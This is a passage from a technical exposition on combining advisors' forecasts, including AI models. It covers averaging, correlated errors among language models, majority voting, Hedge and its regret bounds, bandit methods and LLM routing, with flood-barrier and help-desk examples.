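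The averaging formula also works with unequal weights, and it reconciles the two results. Moving a little weight from the better forecast to the worse one improves the Brier score only if the mean squared difference between the forecasts is larger than the gap between their scores. Readers can calculate both quantities from the published scores.

| | Alur and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
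| Brier score of the AI forecast | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| Brier score of the market | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| Gap between the scores | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Mean squared difference between the forecasts | about 0.044 | about 0.034 |
| Score of the blend | 0.106 | 0.189 (half AI), 0.179 (one-fifth AI) |
| Best weight on the AI | about one-third | none |

In both studies, the AI forecasts typically differed from the market by around 20 percentage points. But the models in Tao and colleagues' study trailed the market in accuracy by almost three times as much as those in the other study, and giving their average any positive weight would not have improved on the market's forecasts for those questions.

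The studies used different questions and gave the models different information. Alur and colleagues' system could run its own follow-up searches, and their study left out sports questions. Tao and colleagues gave every model the same short search excerpts and kept only questions on which the market itself was unsure. Averaging cannot supply information that none of the models has seen, and in the cases where models trailed the market badly, Tao and colleagues traced nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not received as to information they had misread.

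The number of outcomes affects how far to trust either result. Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. On a separate set of 76 questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). A blend with estimated weights gave the market about 14% and scored 0.079 on questions left out of the estimation, slightly worse than the AI alone. This is another instance of the combination puzzle, here with too few questions to estimate even one weight reliably.

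The flood office can rule out some combinations without waiting for floods. The best possible weighted average of two forecasts improves on the better one by at most a quarter of their mean squared difference, which the office can calculate from the forecasts alone. If a second AI typically differs from the first by 5 percentage points, averaging them can improve the Brier score by at most about 0.0006. If they typically differ by 20 points, the limit is 0.01, and the office needs outcomes to find out how much of that improvement it can get. It could also adjust the weights after every flood or dry week, using methods that limit its losses even if the advisors' quality keeps changing.

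## When AI models make the same mistakes

Averaging and voting remove only the errors that advisors do not share. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that if advisors make independent errors and each answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each advisor is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% of the time on a panel of nine.

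Independence means that one advisor's mistake on a question does not change the chance that another gets it wrong. If the nine advisors were copies of one model, the majority would still be right only 70% of the time.

### The effective number of advisors

The *error correlation* ρ is the degree to which two advisors err on the same cases and in the same direction. It is 0 for independent advisors and 1 for copies. Suppose *k* advisors have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of

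σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.

With *n* independent advisors it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisors,

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation | 3 advisors are worth | 10 advisors are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The limit is 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.77 even a thousand advisors are worth no more than 1.3 independent ones.

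The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose three advisors each get 20% of questions wrong, and each pair fails together on 6%. The majority is wrong on 6% of questions if all three pairs fail on the same ones, but on 18% if each pair fails on different ones, even though the correlations are the same in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a larger group fails together.

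### Forecasts of the same event

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models function as "a single oracle with noise". At that correlation, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisors.

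The figure overstates how much the models' judgements have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose floods came at random in half of all weeks, and three advisors' forecasts scattered independently around 50%, typically by 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, and the formula would count them as 1.1 advisors. Yet averaging their forecasts would remove two-thirds of the avoidable squared error, which comes from the scatter around 50%.

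Chance cannot explain all of the models' errors, however. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the crowd's error was unavoidable and unrelated to the models' remaining errors, those remaining errors have a correlation of roughly 0.5, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough because the crowd may have had news that the models lacked. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data, although the correlation between the models' total errors was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

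All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation doesn't measure a constant bias like this, and averaging the models' forecasts doesn't remove it. An office with enough past outcomes can estimate the bias and subtract it. For comparison, Spiro cites a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

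### The same wrong answers

Exam questions avoid the problem of random outcomes because the correct answer is fixed in advance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace, each answering more than 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

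Random picking is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Comparing pairs of models avoids that problem, and it showed that more accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often, while being from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. Accuracy had a similar effect when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Someone who picks the top three models from a leaderboard therefore tends to get advisors that are accurate but less independent than most.

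Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each.

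| | Share of questions correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models fail together. Shared errors did lower the panel's accuracy a lot, since 15 independent advisors with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. But the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who did not know which models were best. The panel also included two models that scored below 60%, so shared errors are not the only reason it scored lower than the best model.

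The 98.4% is weak evidence that the models collectively knew the answers. If 15 advisors guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

### Hard questions or shared mistakes

Models can fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, and errors are independent within each type. Each model is then right 75% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.21. A majority vote of three models is right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if every question were equally hard.

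Shared mistakes make a panel of models less accurate whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that was trained differently may correct a mistake that the others learned from the same source, but it may do no better on a question that is hard for all models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate the two causes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supported, contradicted or left open another, and Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct. On 1,000 such items, the models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping items according to how much the 100 people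 disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard, so the true share may be larger. Kohli's figures for people suggest that differences between items matter a good deal. In three datasets, ten human answers counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes under the same formula. Kohli drew those answers independently for each item, so the entire loss came from these differences.

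Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used (Garg worked on both papers). They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

However, the difficulty estimates came from the AI models' own answers, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any correlation.

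It is unclear from the Helm results whether those models share errors beyond what question difficulty explains. The evidence is clearer for the HuggingFace models because they formed two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their accuracy or their strongest subjects.

### Questions that every model fails

Answer format affects these measurements too. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that are both wrong have only three answers to choose from, so they often pick the same one by chance. Lucky guesses can also hide questions that no model can answer.

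Chen gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, there was practically no question that every model missed. Without them, every model missed the same 10 questions, or 12.7%. AI judges graded the free answers, and the small sample leaves a range of about 6% to 22% around that figure, but the difference is still large. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a panel of models look safer than it will be when users ask open questions.

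In mathematics, 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote can recover the right answer to those problems, because no model gave it. Anyone assembling a panel should therefore count how often all the models fail together instead of estimating it from the correlations.

### Split votes and unanimous votes

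People who consult several models may take disagreement as a sign that none can be trusted. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel of good advisors is visibly split, with at least two advisors on each side. With 20 independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the panel splits on 61% of questions, yet the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. On average, two of the 20 advisors are wrong on each question, so some disagreement is normal. If each advisor is right only 70% of the time, a split is more likely than a correct majority in panels of 14 or more.

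The size of the majority still carries information. If the advisors are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a lead of *m* votes makes the odds that the majority is right

(*p* / (1 − *p*))*ᵐ*.

With 14 advisors that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. After an 8–6 vote, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%.

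Twenty independent advisors that are each right 90% of the time would be unanimous on only about 12% of questions. If a real panel agrees much more often, either many of the questions are easy or the advisors share errors. The votes on a single question cannot show which, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, as Sasahara and colleagues point out.

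Even rare shared mistakes can make unanimity unreliable. Suppose all 20 advisors make the same mistake on 2% of questions, and on the rest they are independent and each 92% accurate. Each advisor is then right about 90% of the time overall. The panel is unanimous on about 20% of questions, and about one in ten of those unanimous answers is wrong. When at least one advisor dissents, the majority is wrong less than one time in a million, because the question can't be one of the 2% that all the advisors get wrong.

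Real panels are less extreme. In Kohli's test of nine models, unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. When at least one model dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at most 5% of the unanimous answers were wrong. In both tests, unanimity was still good evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine or 15 independent models would be.

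Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be weaker evidence still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to hard science and mathematics questions. Each run consisted of 50 answers to one question. The share of answers that agreed had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether the most common answer was right. In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on the science questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

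Some of this agreement reflected an answer's position in the list of options rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was also wrong on 36% of the questions where it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

Asking a model from another company does not fully solve the problem. In a small check of 46 questions, there were 14 that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

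### Choosing models that err differently

Buying models from several companies did little to make their errors independent in Kohli's test. The average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9, a slightly larger drop than losing two members would explain. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also reduced the figure to 1.9.

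Choosing models because they often disagree can backfire, since weak models disagree more. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 three-model panels from 30 models. The members' accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in how often they disagreed. The majority vote beat the panel's best member in only 10% of panels. This rose to 19% when Kim identified the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half.

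Panels whose members failed together more often gained less from voting (rank correlation −0.43, after allowing for accuracy). This supports choosing models that rarely fail together, but the relationship was too weak to predict reliably which panels would beat their best member.

Diversity helped more clearly when Chen combined models of roughly equal accuracy. Panels of three different models had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for three answers from the best single model. The mixed panels were about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. In mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, majority votes on the harder questions were on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member.

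If a second flood AI's errors had a correlation of 0.77 with the first's, a simple average of the two would beat the first alone only if the second's typical error were no more than about 13% larger than the first's.

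## Learning whom to follow from a running record

Weights estimated for averaging the advisors' advice can be out of date by the time anyone uses them. A method called *Hedge* does not need such estimates. The decision maker keeps a running total of each advisor's losses and relies more on the advisors with smaller totals. Its performance guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so the future does not have to resemble the past.

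The guarantee is about *regret*, the decision maker's total loss minus that of the best single advisor in hindsight. A *no-regret method* is one whose regret per decision goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, whatever the outcomes.

Following the advisor with the smallest total loss so far does not achieve this. Suppose two advisors take turns at being wrong, and the one in the lead is always the next to fail. Following the leader then loses almost every time, while each advisor loses only half the time. The rule does work when conditions are stable, where its regret stops growing, as Seldin (2026) explains in the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Hedge also works in the alternating case because it never relies entirely on one advisor.

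### The method

Hedge works as follows:

1. Give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. Before each decision, pick one advisor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow it.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply every advisor's weight by exp(−η × loss), including the weights of advisors that nobody followed.
4. Return to step 2.

The learning rate, η (eta), sets how strongly one loss reduces a weight. Seldin traces the method to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) credits the version called Hedge to Freund and Schapire in 1997.

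Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so the flood office divides its costs by 10. Closing the barrier then costs 0.1 and an unprotected flood costs 1. Suppose the office has four advisors: the AI, the river-gauge rule, a rule that always closes the barrier, and its fallback of never closing it. The table shows three weeks with η = 1, which is higher than the office would normally choose but makes the changes easy to see.

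| | AI | Gauge rule | Always close | Never close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in week 1 (dry, alarm from the AI only) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weight after week 1 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Loss in week 2 (flood, both alarms) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight after week 2 | 0.819 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.368 |
| Loss in week 3 (dry, no alarm) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weight after week 3 | 0.819 | 0.905 | 0.741 | 0.368 |
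| Chance of being followed in week 4 | 29% | 32% | 26% | 13% |

In week 1 the office has a 25% chance of following each advisor, and two of them recommend closing, so its expected loss is 0.05. In week 2 there is still a 26% chance that the office follows its fallback and leaves the barrier open, so the expected loss is 0.336. In week 3 it is 0.028. The total is 0.414, compared with 0.1 for the gauge rule, so the regret is 0.314, or about 3 units at the office's prices. One flood halved the fallback's share of the weight, and the AI's false alarm hardly changed the weights.

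A barrier is either open or closed, so the office has to pick an advisor at random. When the advice is a number, the decision maker can instead average the forecasts using the same weights, as *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) does. With squared error as the loss, the averaging inequality means that the averaged forecast never has a higher loss than the expected loss of the random choice.

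The likelihood ratio is a special case of the same method. If an advisor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and η is 1, its weight equals its likelihood. With two advisors, each one's share of the total weight is then the running score that Kavaler and Smorodinsky proposed.

### Deriving the regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight of all the advisors. Let *N* be the number of advisors, *T* the number of decisions, *H* the office's total expected loss and *L\** the total loss of the best advisor.

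1. The total weight starts at *N*. After *T* decisions, it is at least the best advisor's own weight, exp(−η*L\**).
2. At each decision, the total is multiplied by the average of exp(−η × loss) over the advisors, each counted according to its share. If the office's expected loss on that decision is *h*, this average is at most exp(−η*h* + η²/8). The inequality is known as Hoeffding's lemma, and it requires losses between 0 and 1.
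3. Multiplying these factors over all *T* decisions shows that the final total is at most *N* exp(−η*H* + η²*T*/8).
4. The lower limit in step 1 cannot exceed the upper limit in step 3. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

*H* − *L\** ≤ ln *N* / η + η*T*/8.

The first term is the price of starting without knowing which advisor is best, and the second is the price of reacting to individual outcomes. A higher learning rate lowers the first and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and the bound is then

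√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For four advisors and 1,000 decisions, the best η is about 0.105 and the bound is 26.3, or 0.026 per decision. One of the four advisors is the fallback of never closing the barrier, so the office's expected total loss exceeds the fallback's by at most 26.3. This holds whatever the river does, even if the other three advisors' advice is uninformative.

The bound also holds however strongly the advisors' errors correlate, and it grows slowly as advisors are added, from 26.3 with four advisors to 42.9 with 40. Copies of an advisor do no harm beyond taking up starting weight.

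No method can guarantee a substantially smaller regret when there are many advisors and many decisions. Seldin explains why with an example in which a fair coin decides every loss. Every method then loses half the time on average, but the luckiest of *N* advisors loses about √((*T*/2) ln *N*) fewer times. No advisor has any skill, so the regret comes entirely from comparing the office with the luckiest one.

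The office has to know *T* in advance to choose the best η. If it doesn't know *T*, it can lower η as decisions accumulate, setting it to 2√(ln *N* / *t*) for decision *t*. Seldin gives the resulting bound as √(*T* ln *N*), which is 37.2 for 1,000 decisions.

### Rare decisions

The regret per decision shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. The table lists the bounds for four advisors, with the last column converted back to the flood office's prices.

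| Decisions | Time, at one a week | Bound per decision | Flood office, units a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 2 years | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 192 years | 0.008 | 0.08 |

After 100 weeks the bound is 0.83, more than the 0.8 a week that never closing the barrier costs, so it barely limits how badly the office might have done. The bound takes about 320 weeks, or six years, to fall below 0.464, the weekly saving from using the gauge rule instead of never closing. A help desk that answers 1,000 questions a day would have a bound of 0.026 per question after one day. Someone choosing a surgeon or a merger partner makes only a few such decisions in a lifetime, so the bound gives them practically no protection.

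This calculation is too pessimistic for the flood office because it assumes that all 10 units are at stake every week. The losses from following the four advisors differ by at most 1 unit in a dry week and 9 in a flood week, and Hoeffding's lemma uses only the square of that difference. With floods in 8% of weeks, the bound for 1,000 weeks falls from 263 units to 72, and the bound for 100 weeks falls from 83 to 23. To get these smaller bounds, the office has to set η using a rough estimate of how often floods come. Even without that adjustment, its expected regret over 1,000 weeks would be only about 75 units if the advisors performed as described. The bounds require a known largest loss, so they don't cover a disaster with unlimited losses.

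Regret can also level off when one advisor is steadily better than the rest. According to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025), Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that if the best advisor leads by Δ per decision on average, the total regret of a version of Hedge is at most of order ln *N* / Δ. This result is of little use for choosing between the AI and the gauge rule because their average costs differ by only 0.016 units a week, but for the same reason, choosing the wrong one adds little to the average cost.

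Scoring forecasts instead of decisions makes learning faster. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) reviews a stronger guarantee, which keeps total regret below a fixed limit for a class of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. If the office averages four forecasts using Hedge's weights with η = 1/2, the limit is 2 ln 4, or about 2.8. After 100 weeks, the office's average Brier score is at most 0.028 worse than the best forecaster's. A better Brier score can still lead to worse decisions, as with the average of the AI's and the gauge rule's forecasts.

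The guarantee is weaker when outcomes are learned late. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, outcomes arrive in batches, so the weights stay fixed within each batch and then change according to its total loss. If the flood office got its cost figures only once a quarter, each quarter would count as one decision with up to 13 times the loss of a weekly decision, and the regret bound would be √13, or about 3.6, times as large.

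When outcomes are expensive to measure, a decision maker can choose which ones to measure. Goebel and colleagues study vineyard managers who need to know how much cold their dormant vines can survive. Each measurement requires field samples and laboratory work, so a manager typically gets two to five a season. With four advisors and five outcomes, Hedge's bound is 0.37 per decision, more than a third of the largest possible loss.

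The method divides the season into periods and takes one measurement in each. It looks for a day when the advisors with the most weight disagree, because a measurement then best shows which of them are more accurate. The period may end before a better day comes, so the method uses weather records from earlier years to judge how much disagreement to expect. In tests on simulated crops and real grape data, it predicted better than both the original advisors and measuring at regular intervals. This success depends on starting with at least one good advisor in the pool, not on the guarantee for a long record.

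### When the best advisor changes

A long record can delay the switch to a better model after an update. Suppose a help desk uses two AI models and counts each wrong answer as a loss of 1. Over 5,000 questions, model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 20%. An update then makes A wrong 30% of the time. B's error rate is now 10 percentage points lower, but A has made about 500 fewer errors in total, so Hedge takes another 5,000 questions to give the two equal weights. Over those questions, the desk gives about 500 more wrong answers than it would have if it had switched to B immediately.

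*Fixed Share* prevents the weights from becoming so unequal. After each Hedge update, it takes a fraction α of every advisor's weight and divides the total equally among all advisors. With α = 0 the method is ordinary Hedge, and with α = 1 the weights are always equal. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth with the method and with being the first to consider a best advisor that changes over time.

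In the help-desk example, if η is 0.1 and α is 0.001, model B keeps about 5% of the weight even while it is worse, which adds about 25 wrong answers over the first 5,000 questions. After the update, B reaches half the weight within about 250 questions instead of 5,000, and the change adds about 25 wrong answers instead of 500.

Such flexibility raises Hedge's worst-case bound. A plan such as "follow the AI until week 400, then the gauge rule" can count as an advisor. With four real advisors and 1,000 decisions, there are about 12,000 plans with at most one switch, and including them raises the bound from 26.3 to 68.5. Allowing up to five switches raises it to 135. If plans may switch every week, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the bound is 833 out of a possible 1,000. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) notes that no method can keep up with every sequence of switches.

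Tracking thousands of plans separately would be slow. Fixed Share stores only one weight per advisor, but *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that it is equivalent to running exponential weights over all the plans with suitable starting weights. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, its regret against the best plan with at most *m* switches is of order √(*Tm* ln(*NT*)).

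The user still has to choose α, which amounts to guessing how often the best advisor changes. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* presents a method that avoids this choice and has an only slightly worse bound. A help desk that knows when its supplier updates a model has a simpler option, which is to treat the updated model as a new advisor with a fresh starting weight.

### When only the chosen advice can be scored

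Hedge needs every advisor's loss after every decision. The flood office has this information, but a help desk that sends each question to one model sees only that model's answer, just as the lender saw results only for the loans it approved. Computer scientists call this *bandit feedback*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine.

*EXP3* adapts Hedge to this situation by estimating the missing losses. After following an advisor that had probability *p* of being chosen, the desk records that advisor's loss divided by *p*, and zero for all the others. For example, if an advisor had a 25% chance of being chosen and its answer had a loss of 0.1, the desk records 0.4. It would record 0 the other 75% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.1, the advisor's actual loss. The desk then updates the weights as in Hedge.

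The estimates are right on average but noisy, particularly for advisors that the desk seldom follows. Seldin proves that expected regret is at most √(2*NT* ln *N*). For four advisors and 1,000 decisions, this bound is 105, four times Hedge's 26.3, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.026 per decision takes 16,000 decisions instead of 1,000. A factor of two comes from seeing one loss instead of four, and another from a cruder step in the proof, used because Hoeffding's lemma does not help when an estimated loss can be far above 1. Better methods remove a logarithmic factor, but none can avoid a worst-case regret of order √(*NT*).

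Learning is easier if each advisor's average quality is stable. The usual method is then *UCB* (upper confidence bound), which follows the advisor whose estimated payoff plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. The margin shrinks as an advisor's record grows, so an advisor with a short record may be chosen over one with a higher estimate. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, but it can fail badly if the outcomes change in an unfavourable pattern.

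A decision maker can sometimes score an advisor without following it. In one of Seldin's exercises, a person can see the result of only one option per round, but it need not be the option they chose. If the options' quality is stable, regret then stops growing. A help desk could get much of this benefit by occasionally asking a second model the same question and scoring its answer without sending it to the customer.

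*Not-a-Bandit* (2025) gives an example where a system can score every advisor. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts the next few words and a large one checks them, which speeds up the large model. The system chooses among several drafting models and can score all of them against the large model's output. Hedge and its variants outperformed the bandit methods in the paper's experiments.

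### Staying close to the fallback while learning

Hedge's regret against the fallback is bounded, but most of it may come early, when an organisation can least afford it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) address this in *Conservative Bandits* with the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The company's total payoff must stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the current website would have earned, where α is 0.1. (This α is unrelated to the one in Fixed Share.)

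Conservative UCB keeps a budget, the total payoff so far minus the required minimum. Before taking the option UCB selects, it calculates a cautious estimate of what the budget would be afterwards. If that estimate is negative, it uses the default instead and lets the budget grow.

Suppose a help desk's default model answers 80% of questions correctly, and each correct answer scores 1. With α = 0.1, the desk has to average at least 0.72 per question. Each question it sends to the default adds 0.08 to the budget. A question sent to an untested model could use up 0.72, so the desk first has to send nine questions to the default. As evidence about the new model accumulates, the cautious estimate of its accuracy rises, and each trial uses less of the budget. Once that estimate is above 72%, the desk can use the model as often as it likes.

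The constraint holds at every point with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, provided that each option's average payoff is stable. Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint adds regret of order *N*/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, where μ₀ is the default's average payoff. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the added regret, but the added regret hardly grows as decisions accumulate. Using only the default until the reserve is large enough for unrestricted learning is simpler but much worse, because it multiplies the ordinary regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 12.5 in the help-desk example.

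Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs under these conditions. If outcomes can follow any pattern, the extra regret rises to order *N*/(αμ₀)². They leave open whether that increase is unavoidable or a weakness of their method.

The flood office can apply a similar rule to its actual costs. Suppose it allows itself to spend 10% more than never closing would cost, an extra 0.08 units a week on average. A needless closure costs 1 unit, so the office can act on an alarm after 13 weeks, having given up about 6 units of savings while it waited. If the alarm is false, it has to wait about another 12 weeks before it can act again. If a flood comes, which happens after 39% of the AI's alarms, the closure saves 9 units, as much as nine needless closures cost.

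Other versions change what the limit applies to. Wu and colleagues mainly limit expected payoffs, whereas *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits actual payoffs. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every decision to reach the minimum, so earlier gains cannot make up for a risky trial. Under such a rule, the flood office could not act on an alarm until it had other evidence that the alarm was good, such as a record it had kept while leaving the barrier open.

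Guaranteeing results nearly as good as the fallback's requires a much smaller sacrifice when every advisor's loss is visible, as it is for the flood office but usually not for a help desk. Wu and colleagues report from earlier research that regret against one chosen default can then stay below a constant, with almost no increase in regret against the best advisor.

### Choosing a language model for each question

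Companies that use several language models often have a *router*, a program that chooses which model answers each question. A router gets bandit feedback, meaning it sees at most the result of the model it chose, and often it doesn't see even that because users rarely rate answers. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) assume that a router can buy a limited number of scores from people or from a stronger model. They define regret against the model with the highest expected score on each question, a harder standard than the best single model overall.

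The router estimates each model's score from a numerical description of the question. At regular intervals, it gets scores for the past questions that would reduce its uncertainty most, which tend to be unlike those it has already scored. The regret bound is of order *dT*/√*m* if every model's answer to a chosen question is scored, where *m* is the number of scoring rounds and *d* is the number of features that describe a question. The bound is √*N* times larger if only the answer the router used is scored.

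Wei and colleagues tested this on RouterBench and Nectar, two collections of questions with already scored answers from several models. The table shows the regret on Nectar over 60,000 questions with six models. The baseline always scores the latest question instead of choosing which question to score.

| Scoring rounds | All six answers scored, chosen questions | All six answers scored, baseline | One answer scored, chosen questions | One answer scored, baseline |
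|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Choosing the questions helped when only one answer was scored per round, cutting regret by a quarter with 20,000 rounds. When all six answers were scored, it made almost no difference, and the baseline did slightly better with 1,000 rounds. Wei and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than the baseline, but that is true for only half of this table.

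Comparing models on the same questions mattered much more. Scoring all six answers in a thousand rounds took 6,000 scores and resulted in a regret below 700. Scoring one answer per round for 20,000 rounds resulted in more than twice as much. A company would have to pay for five extra answers in each of those thousand rounds, but that adds only 5,000 answers to 60,000.

These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, and from fixed collections of questions. GPT-4 scored the Nectar answers, some of which were its own, so the router may have partly learned GPT-4's preferences. No regret bound corrects for a biased scorer, because every loss in the record comes from that scorer.

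Suppliers also change their models and prices without warning. Taberner-Miller (2026) designed *ParetoBandit* for this situation, as a UCB-based router that gradually discounts old evidence. At the paper's example discount rate, a score from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and a score from 1,000 requests ago counts 5% as much. The router also raises a penalty on expensive models whenever recent spending exceeds a target.

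In tests on 1,824 questions, ParetoBandit chose among three models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive of which cost about 530 times as much per request as the cheapest. Spending stayed within 0.4% of the target. When prices or quality shifted, adapting raised the average score by up to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The router needed about 142 requests to start using a newly added model appropriately. When one model's quality fell, a simpler router without the spending control detected the decline but overshot its cost target by up to 6.9 times. The known regret proofs don't cover ParetoBandit's combination of discounting and cost control, so the evidence for it is experimental.

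*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proves a regret bound for a related router that uses only recent evidence and can always choose a free fallback. Using a short window of evidence lets the router adapt quickly after a model is updated, but requires more paid checks. A longer window gives steadier estimates, but they may describe the model as it was before the update.

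### Learning the best committee

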